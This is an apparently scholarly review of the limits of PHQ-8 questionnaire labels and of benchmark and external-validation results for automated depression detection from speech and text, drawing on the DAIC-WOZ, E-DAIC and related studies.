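*Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) compared the percentage of people who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9 with the percentage who have major depression. In 44 of the studies with semi-structured interviews, covering 9,242 people, an average of 24.6% scored 10 or more and 12.1% had major depression.

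The questionnaire's accuracy would lead us to expect a gap of that size. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 people have major depression. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the questionnaire flags 102 of them. With a specificity of 0.85, it also flags 132 of the other 880. In total, 234 people (23.4%) screen positive, and more than half of them don't have major depression. In studies where fewer than 10% of participants had major depression, there were on average 3.8 positive screens for every diagnosis, compared with 1.3 in studies where at least 20% did.

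Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. A threshold of 14 came closest to the true proportion on average, but individual studies were still off by an average of 4.8 percentage points in either direction. Levis and colleagues estimate that a new study's figure could be anywhere from about 14 points too low to 15 points too high. They compare calling positive screens "depression" to reporting the share of women with a positive mammogram as the prevalence of breast cancer.

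It is uncertain how many of the people labelled "depressed" in the DAIC recordings have major depression. About 30% of the DAIC-WOZ participants screened positive. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 in this group, about 21% would have the disorder, and roughly four in ten "depressed" labels would be wrong. But nearly all the data behind the 0.85 come from patients in health care, whose illnesses can themselves cause tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. Specificity must be higher in the general public. In the American telephone survey, only 8.6% of people scored 10 or more, so specificity would have been 0.91 even if all of them were false positives. If specificity were 0.95 and sensitivity still 0.85, about 31% of the DAIC-WOZ participants would have major depression. The true figure could plausibly be a fifth or almost a third, and the benchmark labels can't narrow it down.

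### What respondents think the questions ask

The PHQ-8 asks people how often problems have "bothered" them, and every answer option is a frequency. Someone who sleeps ten hours a night and enjoys it has the symptom nearly every day but is never bothered by it. Under the instructions, that person should answer "not at all".

Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, put this case to 503 American adults recruited online and to a clinical group of 349 people who had all scored above 9 on the PHQ-8. In the online group, 55% chose "not at all", compared with only 15% of the clinical group, three quarters of whom chose "nearly every day". The researchers then asked participants how they had chosen the answers they had just given about themselves. Only 21% of the online group and 12% of the clinical group had based their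 answers mainly on how often the problems bothered them. Almost half of each group had based them on how often the problems occurred, and the rest had considered both.

The misreading is clearly common, but how much it distorts the label is less certain. PHQ-8 totals did not differ in either group between people who read the instructions differently. In the clinical group, however, scores on a second depression questionnaire did differ, and how closely several of its items matched the corresponding PHQ-8 items depended on how people had read the instructions. Admitting only people with scores above 9 would also have hidden some of the variation in totals. Both groups answered a slightly adapted form that split questions such as "poor appetite or overeating" in two.

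A trial summarized by epocrates in *A single emphasized word changed PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores* (2026) gives a more direct and larger estimate. Interviewers gave the PHQ-9 by telephone, twice in one call, to 200 American adults with diagnosed or treated depression or anxiety. For half of them, the interviewer stressed the word "bothered" before the second round and explained that symptoms counted only if they were bothersome. Their scores fell by an average of 2.6 points, while the other group's hardly changed. More than half moved into a milder severity category, compared with 12% to 15% of the others. A drop of that size would turn a score of 12 into a negative label. But people who hear the instructions again with a correction may feel that they should lower their answers, so the trial probably overstates how much a person's reading of the printed form alone changes the score.

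In daily life, it may seldom matter whether patients read the PHQ as asking how often they have a symptom or how much it burdens them. In *An intensive longitudinal study on interpretation issues with the PHQ instructions*, Seizer and Schiepek (2026) asked 23 depressed patients to record every day which symptoms they had and how burdensome these were, and to fill in the PHQ-9 every week. Frequency and burden rose and fled together so closely that neither improved the prediction of the weekly score once the other was known. Depressed patients who often oversleep but aren't bothered by it may therefore be rare. Nobody has repeated the test with people who are not depressed, who would make up most of those a screening system assesses.

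### Adding up unlike symptoms

The PHQ-8 total adds up scores for eight different problems, so people with different symptoms can get the same result. Suppose one person scores 3 on loss of interest, low mood, feelings of failure and poor concentration, and 0 on everything else. Another scores 3 on sleep, tiredness, appetite and slowed or restless movement, and 0 on the rest. Both total 12 and get the label "depressed", though they have no symptoms in common. The second person could not be diagnosed with major depression on these answers, because they include neither low mood nor loss of interest. An overactive thyroid or caring for a newborn might explain that person's symptoms.

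Diagnosis has a similar problem. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, point out that two patients with major depression may not share a single symptom. A diagnosis requires five of nine criteria, so any two patients must share at least one, but a criterion can cover opposites, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much. The PHQ-8 items combine the same opposites. The label therefore does not define one way of sounding depressed that a system could look for, and the two people who scored 12 would presumably tell Ellie quite different things.

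Whether a single total makes sense depends partly on whether all eight items reflect one underlying severity. If they do, a one-factor model should account for the correlations between them. In some samples it does not, and Panayiotou and colleagues cite research in which the bodily symptoms formed a separate factor. In *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, a validation in Spanish primary care, one factor fitted the PHQ-8 answers reasonably well, although its error statistic of 0.10 is at the loose end of what statisticians usually accept. The items are related closely enough for the total to rank people by overall severity, but it gives much less information about which symptoms they have.

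The PHQ-8 total is not specific to depression. Shani and Stade cite evidence that self-report scales like it partly measure general distress or anxiety. In the DAIC interviews, people with high PHQ-8 scores also tend to score high for post-traumatic stress.

### What the PHQ-8 has in its favor

Despite these faults, the PHQ-8 is a better label than most realistic alternatives. A semi-structured interview takes a trained clinician's time for every participant, which is impractical for most projects that need hundreds of recordings. Shani and Stade consider clinicians' interviews the best standard but accept a thoroughly tested questionnaire as an alternative. They are much more critical of common substitutes, such as assuming that people who post in an online depression forum are depressed.

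The PHQ-8 also gives fairly stable results. *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience* cites a correlation of 0.89 between scores taken a short time apart, and internal consistency (how well the items agree with one another) of 0.82 to 0.89. *Cross-Sectional Reference Data From 29 European Countries* cites research establishing that the questions work equivalently across European countries. Developers can give the form again after a month and see whether a system's estimates follow any change in the score.

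Asking outsiders to judge the interviews works much less well. Arseniev-Koehler, Mozgai and Scherer (2018), in *What type of happiness are you looking for?*, drew on 698 interviews from the wider DAIC project. They split the transcripts of 140 participants into 1,523 excerpts of about 100 words and paid three online workers to rate each one for signs of depression. The raters' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their ratings correlated at only 0.29 with the speakers' PHQ-8 scores. Short excerpts give raters little to go on, and in another study that Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues cite, three psychologists who judged people's writing reached an agreement of 0.72.

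The questionnaire also records the patient's own account. Nobody else can directly observe hopelessness or a loss of pleasure. Self-report has biases, since some people play down their symptoms and others lack insight into them, but a clinician's interview also depends on what the patient is willing to say.

### From label errors to system errors

A system trained on PHQ-8 labels fails to reproduce some of them, and some of the labels it does reproduce are wrong. Benchmark results don't include the second kind of error.

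Take 100 people with major depression and a questionnaire with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. It labels 85 of them positive and 15 negative. Now add a system that reproduces the PHQ label with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. It flags 80% of the 85, which is 68 people. It also flags 20% of the 15 whom the questionnaire missed, which is 3 more. In all it finds 71 of the 100, so its sensitivity to major depression is

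0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

The same calculation gives the system a specificity of 71% for major depression. Of 100 people without major depression, 85 score below the questionnaire's cutoff. The system classifies 68 of those 85 as not depressed, along with 3 of the 15 who score at or above the cutoff.

The loss is easier to see in Youden's J, which is 0.70 for the questionnaire against the diagnosis and 0.60 for the system against the questionnaire. The system's J against the diagnosis is the product of the two, 0.42. SIGMA has a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.90 on the E-DAIC test set, and the same adjustment lowers these to about 0.52 and 0.83 against a diagnosis. SIGMA would then find only about half of the people with major depression.

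The calculation assumes that among people with the same PHQ label, the system is equally likely to flag those with and without major depression. It could instead be more likely, or less likely, to flag those with major depression. The table shows three imaginary systems applied to the 1,000 people above, 120 of whom have major depression.

| People flagged by the system | Errors independent | System notices what the form missed | System repeats the form's mistakes |
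|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ positive, major depression (102 people) | 82 | 95 | 69 |
| PHQ positive, no major depression (132) | 105 | 92 | 118 |
| PHQ negative, major depression (18) | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| PHQ negative, no major depression (748) | 150 | 144 | 151 |
| Sensitivity against the PHQ label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity against the PHQ label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity against the diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
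| Specificity against the diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The three systems are indistinguishable on a benchmark that has only PHQ labels, even though one finds 87% of the people with major depression and another finds 59%.

The middle column describes a system that picks up real signs of depression in people who played down their symptoms on the form. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues found interviews in which this might happen. Some participants spoke openly about struggling with depression but had low PHQ-8 scores. One could not "even fathom happiness" but scored only just above the cutoff for mild symptoms. Conversely, a participant who thought a best friend would describe them as happy scored close to the maximum. Not all such mismatches are label errors. Another participant, once diagnosed with depression, described it as something to keep in check for life. A score below 10 may be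 right for that person, because the PHQ-8 covers only the past two weeks.

The last column describes a system that makes the same mistakes as the questionnaire because both depend on what the person chooses to report. Someone with chronic pain may mark "nearly every day" for sleep and tiredness, then tell Ellie about bad nights and exhaustion. Someone who hides low mood on the form will probably hide it in the interview half an hour later. SIGMA and other current systems seem more likely to fit this column because they get most of their accuracy from the words people use. Training adds to the problem, since a model trained to match the questionnaire is also rewarded for matching its mistakes. Only recordings of people who have also had diagnostic interviews could show which column a real system belongs in.

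### How much noise the scores contain

Besides the errors in the yes/no label, the total score has random error, because people's answers vary from one occasion to the next even when their depression does not. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9, Patient Health Questionnaire-8*, estimated this error from the records of 44,085 people in 48 studies. A person's PHQ-8 score has to change by 5.51 points before the change exceeds measurement error with 95% confidence.

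The minimal detectable change is usually calculated as 1.96 × √2 × the standard error of a single score, where √2 enters because a change involves two scores. Solving for the standard error gives about 2 points. A person whose steady level is 10 would usually score between 6 and 14, and could receive either label depending on the day.

Some of a system's apparent error therefore comes from the label. SIGMA's root mean square error is 4.13 points. If random error in the PHQ-8 were 2 points, the remaining error would be √(4.13² − 2²), or about 3.6 points, so most of the error would come from SIGMA itself.

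The effect on correlations follows from a classical result in test theory, the attenuation formula. If *r* is the correlation between two quantities measured without error, the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

*r* × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

where reliability runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means no random error. With a reliability of 0.89 for the PHQ-8, a system that knew everyone's severity perfectly would still correlate with their scores at only √0.89, or 0.94. With the lower value of 0.82, the limit is 0.91. Suppose instead that a system's estimates have a reliability of 0.80 and that severity as the system measures it has a true correlation of 0.80 with severity as the PHQ-8 measures it. The observed correlation would be 0.80 × √(0.80 × 0.89), or about 0.68. SIGMA's concordance correlation of 0.76 is well under the limit, so noise in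 the questionnaire can't be what is holding it back.

The formula covers only random error. A man who falsely denies low mood every time he fills in the form gives reliable answers but gets the wrong label. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A bad morning may make someone seem worse than usual on both the form and that day's interview, and the observed correlation will then overstate how well the system tracks lasting depression.

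Turning the PHQ-8 total into a yes/no label loses information, however good the questionnaire is. Scores of 9 and 10 get opposite labels even though the difference is well within measurement error, while scores of 10 and 24 get the same label. Shani and Stade recommend that researchers model severity as a scale and use categories only as a secondary analysis.

### Wrong flags in the DAIC sets

Some yes/no labels in the DAIC data are wrong because they don't match the PHQ-8 totals they should follow from. Watawana and colleagues corrected such labels in E-DAIC. An evaluation that used the original labels would mark a system wrong on these participants even if the system estimated every score perfectly. Two mismatched labels among 56 test participants would limit a perfect system to 96% accuracy.

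Recalculating every flag from the total removes the error but also changes the test, so results on the corrected flags are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The test groups are so small that a difference of two or three flags could be as large as the improvement a paper reports. One sentence is usually enough to state which version was used, and readers should look for it.

### The circularity objection

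The obvious way to learn someone's PHQ-8 score is to ask the eight questions, which takes a few minutes and gives a score that is exact by definition. A system that estimates the score from a sixteen-minute conversation, with an average error of three points, is a poor substitute, especially if it relies on direct reports of symptoms.

One advantage of screening from speech is that the recording may already exist. A clinic that records its telephone consultations could screen all of them without asking patients to do anything more, and would reach people who never receive a form or never return it. This advantage applies to ordinary calls about other matters, so interviews with Ellie, who asks about mood and sleep, are a weak test of it.

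Another answer is that people may reveal in speech what they hide on a form. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues studied 698 participants, about a quarter of whom scored 0 or 1 on the PHQ-8. They cite a suggestion that researchers discard such participants because scores this low often reflect a wish to appear healthy. But a system trained on these scores learns to classify these people as healthy, so a developer who believes the form misses their depression needs a different label for them.

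The most serious answer is statistical. Suppose that the questionnaire's errors are pure chance. Among people who talk in a particular way, let *p* be the share who have major depression. The share who score 10 or more is then

0.85 × *p* + 0.15 × (1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.70 × *p*

This rises steadily with *p*. A system that learned it exactly would rank people in the same order as one trained on diagnoses, because the random errors average out over many speakers. In principle, it could outperform the questionnaire that supplied its labels, just as the average of many inaccurate thermometers can be more accurate than any one of them.

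A system trained on PHQ-8 labels could in principle be more accurate than the labels themselves, because their errors can average out, but the available data do not meet the conditions for this. Averaging out errors takes many examples, and the DAIC-WOZ training group has only 107 people. The errors must also be unrelated to what people say, and this can easily fail, for example when chronic pain raises a patient's PHQ-8 score and also comes up in the interview. Showing that a speech system improves on the PHQ-8 would require giving the same people the questionnaire, the system and a diagnostic interview, and finding that the system agrees better with the interview. At a threshold of 10, the PHQ-8 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.85 each.

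### When the label changes, the model changes

Using clinicians' diagnoses from medical records may not solve the problems with questionnaire labels. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* tests the effect of changing only the label. The study used the health records of 644,387 American adults from 2012 to 2019 to train decision-tree models that predict depression from demographic details, vital signs, chronic illnesses and social circumstances. It defined depression in three ways: a diagnosis code entered by a provider, a PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27, or both together.

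All three models performed poorly, with AUCs from 0.62 to 0.64. The most sensitive, trained on providers' diagnoses, found only a third of the cases. Gender, race and marital status weighed heavily in that model and much less in the other two. Anxiety was the only predictor that mattered under all three labels.

Clinicians may be readier to diagnose depression in some groups than in others, and the model may have learned this bias, a concern the researchers raise. Differences in who sees a doctor, or in how common depression is, could produce a similar pattern, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. The questionnaire label also counted only people at the very top of the PHQ-9 scale, which has a maximum of 27. This group is much smaller and sicker than those who score 10 or more. The study shows that the choice of label affects what a model learns, but it doesn't evaluate the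 usual PHQ-8 cutoff, and its models used no speech.

Diagnosis codes in medical records also differ greatly from diagnoses made in research interviews. A busy doctor may enter a code to justify a prescription, or leave one out at the patient's request. Shani and Stade suggest that better labels could come from university clinics, many of which routinely record semi-structured diagnostic interviews. Each recording contains both the patient's speech and a clinician's assessment, and a system could learn to predict the severity score from a different part of the conversation than the one that produced it. Privacy is the main obstacle, since the recordings identify the patient and contain a psychiatric history. As a compromise, they propose that clinics keep the recordings and release only measurements extracted from the language.

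## Accuracy on benchmark interviews and on new people

Most published accuracy figures for depression detection measure how well a system reproduces questionnaire labels for people from the same project that supplied its training data, with the same interviewer, equipment and recruitment. These figures are often high enough to suggest that the systems are nearly ready for a clinic, but tests on people recorded elsewhere are rare and have mostly produced much worse results.

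### What the reviews found

*Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a review published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, pooled results from systems that analyse people's own spoken or written words. Average accuracy was 0.80 across 43 studies. Only 16 studies gave enough detail to calculate balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy for those studies was 0.71, equivalent to a Youden's J of 0.42.

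Accuracy can be badly misleading when few cases are positive. One study in the review looked for depression in emails from cancer patients to their care teams, and only 127 of its 4,070 cases had a depression diagnosis. The system was right 92.5% of the time but found only 13% of the depressed patients. Labelling every case as not depressed would have been right about 97% of the time. This effect probably explains part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.71, although the two averages cover different sets of studies.

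More than half of the results in the review came from DAIC recordings, but these count for much less in the pooled average because Fisher and colleagues included only one result per data set. However, they took the best-performing model from each study, which pushes the average up.

*Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) is the largest synthesis for speech, covering 105 studies. Most studies try several models, so Maran and colleagues recorded both the highest and lowest value each study reported for each measure.

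| | Average of each study's best results | Average of each study's worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Youden's J, calculated from the two | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The first column may describe a system that doesn't exist, because a study's highest sensitivity and highest specificity can come from different models. A model that flags nearly everyone, for example, has excellent sensitivity. The second column is too pessimistic, since researchers often include weak models for comparison. Anyone who trains a published design on new recordings should expect results between the two columns, which is a wide range.

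The samples also contain a much larger share of depressed people, 46% on average, than a screening program would meet. At that share, a system with a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.83 has a positive predictive value of 0.81, the same as the average precision Maran and colleagues report. In the American telephone survey, where 8.6% of people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, only 32% of the same system's flags would be correct, and 13% would be correct for a system with the lower pair of figures.

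A 2026 review by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, reports a pooled correlation of 0.605 from 15 models. Zhang and colleagues calculated this from each model's sensitivity and specificity in yes/no classification, so it is not the correlation between estimated and true severity. Under the usual conversion, 0.605 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.80 each. Their prediction interval, the range in which they expect the result of a future study to fall, runs from 0.14 to 0.85. This corresponds to a range from 0.56 each, which is close to guessing, to 0.95 each.

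Zhang and colleagues left out studies that used only public data sets such as DAIC-WOZ, so their result is at least independent of the main benchmark. They also found that models trained on clinicians' diagnoses did better than models trained on self-report scales (0.69 against 0.50), so they recommend clinical labels. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because several of the studies with clinical labels compared patients with healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart than people just above and just below a questionnaire cutoff. Also, three of the eight models with clinical labels come from one Thai study. Zhang and colleagues count 80 separate participants for each of these models, but Fisher and colleagues list only 80 for the whole study.

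### How researchers got their DAIC-WOZ results

Pooling can't correct for problems in the studies themselves. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning in Depression Severity*, looked for every paper up to September 2025 that estimated PHQ-8 scores on DAIC-WOZ and reported a mean absolute error. They found 66 that introduced a new method. Only five of these explained the data preparation, split, model, training and choice of final model well enough for someone else to repeat the work.

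| Practice | Papers, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Reported a single run of the experiment | 54 (82%) |
| Included Ellie's lines in the input | at least 28 (42%) |
| Reported results on a held-out test group | 20 (30%) |
| Published their code | 10 (15%) |
| Put the same speakers in training and evaluation data | at least 6 (9%) |
| Reported *R²* | 4 (6%) |

Danylenko and Unold acknowledge that these reproducibility criteria are stricter than the field's usual practice, and a badly documented result can still be correct. A more worrying problem is that most of the papers reported performance only on the development group, not on a held-out test group. Kang and colleagues' combined system did much worse on the test group than on the development group, so reporting only the development score would have made it look considerably better.

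A single run can mislead because the result depends partly on chance. In a small experiment in *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues ran one simple classifier 50 times, each time with a different random split of people into training and test data. Its accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, so a researcher who ran it only once could have reported either figure in good faith.

Speaker leakage is probably more common than the table suggests, since another 16 papers did not give enough detail for Danylenko and Unold to rule it out. When the training and test sets share speakers, a model can recognise the person instead of the condition. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy dropped sharply on unseen speakers.

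Among the five well-documented papers, those that reported a mean absolute error on the test group had errors between 3.66 and 5.42 points. The lowest errors came from systems that read Ellie's lines as well as the participant's. To find out how good an error of around 5 points is, Danylenko and Unold trained a model on the sound of participants' voices. Its average error on people it had never heard was 5.00 points, similar to several published systems, but its *R²* was slightly below zero (about −0.06), which means it explained none of the variation in scores.

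They describe this as worse than always guessing the mean, but the mean in *R²* is the average score of the people in the test, which nobody would know beforehand. A developer could realistically have guessed the training group's average instead, which gave an error of 5.15 and an *R²* of about −0.10 on the test group. The model did slightly better than that, though not by enough to matter.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what sound could achieve, because Danylenko and Unold deliberately kept the training simple and gave every clip of 10 to 30 seconds the whole person's PHQ-8 score. But the result agrees with SIGMA, where sound alone had almost no relation to the PHQ-8 total. When Danylenko and Unold allowed the same speakers in both the training and validation data, the model's validation error fell to 3.6 points, which would have placed it among the best published systems.

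### Holding out each person in turn

Ishikawa and Duke tested their system on all 275 E-DAIC participants, 86 of whom had positive labels, instead of only the small official test group. For each participant, they trained the system on the other 274 and tested it on that person.

The system combines the participant's words with a single probability of depression from a large language model, gpt-oss-120b. The model reads a transcript of the whole conversation in the role of an expert in psychiatric diagnosis. It was not trained on the PHQ-8 labels.

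| Ishikawa and Duke's system | Macro-F1 | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on participants' words | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Language model's probability only | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Both combined | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

As far as Ishikawa and Duke know, a macro-F1 of 0.723 was the highest reported under this procedure. The combined system found 54 of the 86 people with positive labels and wrongly flagged 34 of the other 189. Many earlier papers claim better results on the official test group.

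The language model alone ranked people better than the combined system did (0.83 against 0.77). Training on 274 interviews seems to have helped with deciding whom to flag, but it made the ranking worse. The language model also needed a cutoff of about 0.15 instead of 0.5, so its probabilities could not be taken literally.

Testing on all 275 people gives a more precise estimate than testing on the official test group alone. For a sensitivity of 0.63, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with all 86 positive labels, and about 20 with the 21 in the official test group. SIGMA's AUC of 0.89 on that group has a margin of roughly 0.10, so it is compatible with the 0.83 that the untrained language model achieved on all 275 people. Some studies use even smaller groups. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) used its own split of E-DAIC and MODMA,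 which left 23 test participants in English, six of them depressed, and ten in Mandarin, five of them depressed. Correctly classifying one more depressed Mandarin speaker would raise the Mandarin sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

Holding out each person in turn tests a method only on new people who answered the same advertisements, were interviewed by Ellie and filled in the same form. All 275 models learned from recordings made in the same way, so the results can't show how well the method works on anyone else.

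### Rankings on the official test group

Researchers usually justify a new system by showing that it beats earlier ones on the official split. To test how reliable such rankings are, Ishikawa and Duke built 96 simple systems from eight combinations of inputs, two ways of averaging over an interview and six learning methods. They scored each system by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test group, dividing them into five parts and testing on each in turn, and again on the test group itself.

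Systems' cross-validation and official test scores agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The top system in cross-validation ranked 20th on the official test, and the top system on the official test ranked 41st in cross-validation. No system was in the top three on both. The two scores ranked about a quarter of all pairs of systems in opposite orders.

They also tested how secure the official winner's position was by drawing 4,000 new test groups at random from the 56 people, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and ranking the systems again on each group. The winner came first in only 32% of the groups, and its position ranged from 1st to about 19th.

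The official test does separate good designs from bad ones, as the rank correlation of 0.70 shows. If all 96 systems were equally good, any one of them would come first about 1% of the time, so coming first 32% of the time is a real sign of quality. But the test can't settle which of two good designs is better, which is what most papers use it for. Not all the disagreement with cross-validation is due to chance, because the test group has no sessions with a human operator. A system that depends on how operators behaved could do well in cross-validation and then do worse on the test.

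### Trained on one data set, tested on another

External validation is a much harder test. Ishikawa and Duke ran two published systems, unchanged, on other collections. One was developed on CMDC and uses transcripts of Chinese interviews. The other was developed on the Italian ANDROIDS interviews and has a voice model and a text model. Both had scored about 0.95 on people from their own datasets whom they had not trained on.

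| System | Tested on | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese text system | MODMA (Chinese) | 36 | 0.265 | 0.67 |
| | PDCH (Chinese), cutoff 8 | 62 | 0.127 | 0.56 |
| | PDCH, cutoff 17 | 62 | 0.361 | 0.44 |
| | PDCH, cutoff 24 | 62 | 0.446 | 0.42 |
| | ANDROIDS (Italian) | 116 | 0.420 | 0.47 |
| | E-DAIC (English) | 275 | 0.238 | 0.58 |
| Italian system, voice only | CMDC (Chinese) | 78 | 0.647 | 0.77 |
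| | PDCH | 62 | 0.472 | 0.63 |
| | MODMA | 36 | 0.390 | 0.48 |
| | E-DAIC | 275 | 0.250 | 0.52 |

Several of the macro-F1 scores are exactly what a system would get by giving everyone the same answer. On E-DAIC, a system that labels all 275 people as depressed has an F1 of 2 × 86 / (2 × 86 + 189), or 0.476, for the depressed group and 0 for the rest. These average to 0.238, which is the Chinese system's score. Its three scores on PDCH fit a system that labeled all 62 patients as not depressed, if 9, 35 and 50 of them were below the three cutoffs. The rise from 0.127 to 0.446 would then occur only because more patients count as "not depressed" when the cutoff is higher.

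Much of the drop in performance came from the cutoff. On unfamiliar recordings, the systems' outputs shifted up or down as a whole, so everybody fell on one side of the original cutoff of 0.5. A clinic could fix that by choosing a new cutoff from local interviews with known labels, but only if the system still ranked people in roughly the right order, and the AUCs show that it mostly did not. The Chinese system had an AUC of 0.98 on its original benchmark and between 0.42 and 0.67 on the other datasets. Even in the same language, its ranking was only modestly better than guessing on MODMA and close to guessing on PDCH.

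The Italian voice model was the exception, with an AUC of 0.77 on Chinese speakers in CMDC. If this held up, it would suggest that some vocal signs of depression carry over between languages. But the same model did no better than chance on MODMA and E-DAIC, and the CMDC result comes from 78 people. Ishikawa and Duke decline to conclude that voice transfers better than text, partly because the Italian text model used a language network built for Italian and could hardly have worked on Chinese.

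These collections differ in so many ways that the tests can't show what made the systems perform worse. The tests also cover only two pipelines, so they don't rule out that other systems transfer. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work in which detectors transferred reasonably well between European languages but often failed between tonal languages such as Chinese and non-tonal ones such as English. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its models trained on English data mostly had weighted F1 scores above 70% to 80% on other data sets. However, weighted F1 gives the larger group more influence, and the study pools several conditions. Two of the three English data sets it names are on Alzheimer's disease, and its models trained on MODMA transferred poorly to all the other data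 sets.

Accuracy holds up much better when the setting stays the same. Fisher and colleagues list a study of a Romanian system trained on interviews with a chatbot called aiCARE. Its accuracy was 0.84 both in its first test and on 765 new people who talked to the same chatbot. The system learned to sort replies into the questionnaire's own answer options, from "not at all" to "nearly every day", which is close to reading answers off a form. In another study on the list, a model trained on E-DAIC was tested on 20 university students answering open questions and put 65% of them in the right severity group.

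### Short voice recordings from 773 people

Sha and colleagues re-examined the 25 speech studies reviewed in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning using speech samples in depression* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Twenty used DAIC-WOZ. Twelve had speaker leakage or were at high risk of it, and only one repeated its experiment with different random seeds.

The evidence of leakage is stronger for some of the twelve than for others. For several, Sha and colleagues found the same participants in training and evaluation data. For two, the evidence is that performance on training and validation data rose together "suspiciously". If leakage explained most of the published success, the twelve suspect studies would be expected to score higher than the other thirteen, but the Youden's J values that Sha and colleagues list average about 0.57 and 0.56 respectively. Undocumented leakage among the thirteen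 could hide a difference, and so could the choice of data. Still, removing the suspect studies would barely change the average published result, so a new test was needed.

That test used Bridge2AI, a collection of voice recordings from five specialty clinics in North America. It includes PHQ-9 scores for 773 people, about 100 of whom (13%) scored 10 or more. The equipment and surroundings varied, as they would in practice. Participants read aloud the "Rainbow passage", a few sentences about how rainbows form, and retold a story they had heard.

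Sha and colleagues looked at the correlation between depression and eleven measurements that had seemed promising in earlier work, including pitch variation, jitter and speaking rate. The strongest correlation was −0.08, for speaking rate. Its direction fits the theory that depressed people speak more slowly, but it would account for less than 1% of the variation. They then trained three standard classifiers on these measurements, and a neural network on the sequence of MFCCs. They never put the same speaker in both the training and test groups, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits for the classifiers and 20 for the network.

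| Bridge2AI, depression | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

None of them did meaningfully better than guessing. The two with the best accuracy got it by clearing nearly everybody.

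A short reading task is not a fair test of most current systems built for interviews. SIGMA gets nearly all of its accuracy from the transcript, and Kang and colleagues' best combination used only words and timing. Someone reading about rainbows doesn't choose the words, can't mention sleeping badly, and has no question to hesitate over. The Bridge2AI result comes from a reading task, so it provides almost no evidence about these systems.

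The study by Sha and colleagues bears on a different claim, that depression changes the sound of a voice whatever the person is saying. Screening from a few seconds of speech on a phone depends on that claim. The study's 100 positive cases, in mixed recording conditions, should be enough to reveal a large effect, but there are three reasons for caution. Sha and colleagues had no access to the raw audio, so they couldn't try the large pretrained speech networks that newer systems use. Many participants were attending the clinics because of neurological or voice disorders, which also change the voice and could mask the effect of depression. The passage was also very short.

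The story-retelling task partly answers the objection about reading, since people used their own words and the results were essentially the same, but they were still retelling somebody else's story. Maran and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between types of speaking task across published studies. However, 76 of their 105 studies used free speech and only 38 used reading, and the results varied so much that they could easily have missed a moderate difference. A direct comparison would need recordings of the same people reading aloud and being interviewed. ANDROIDS has both for about 110 people, enough for a first attempt.

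### The most favorable large samples

The better results in large samples come from text. The table shows studies that reported an AUC and had more than 1,000 participants or texts. The first four are from Fisher and colleagues' list.

| Source of the text | Size | Label | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to an app's questions about work, home and other topics | 11,000 people | PHQ-8 | 0.82 |
| Exchanges with a therapist | 6,551 people | PHQ-9 | 0.67 |
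| Emails from cancer patients to their care teams | 4,070 | Diagnosis codes | 0.54 |
| Clinical interviews | 1,433 people | PHQ-9 | 0.77 |
| Conversations with an AI mental health service | 3,953 people | PHQ-9 | 0.88 |

The labels and populations differ, so the order proves little, but it fits the idea that these systems work best when people are talking about how they are. The app study is the most relevant to interviews with Ellie. Everyone in it answered questions about ordinary subjects, and about 27% of the samples came from people with positive labels. Sensitivity and specificity were both 0.75, close to the results of Ishikawa and Duke's best system on E-DAIC, and the sample was forty times larger. In the telephone survey population, about 22% of the flags from a system with this accuracy would be correct.

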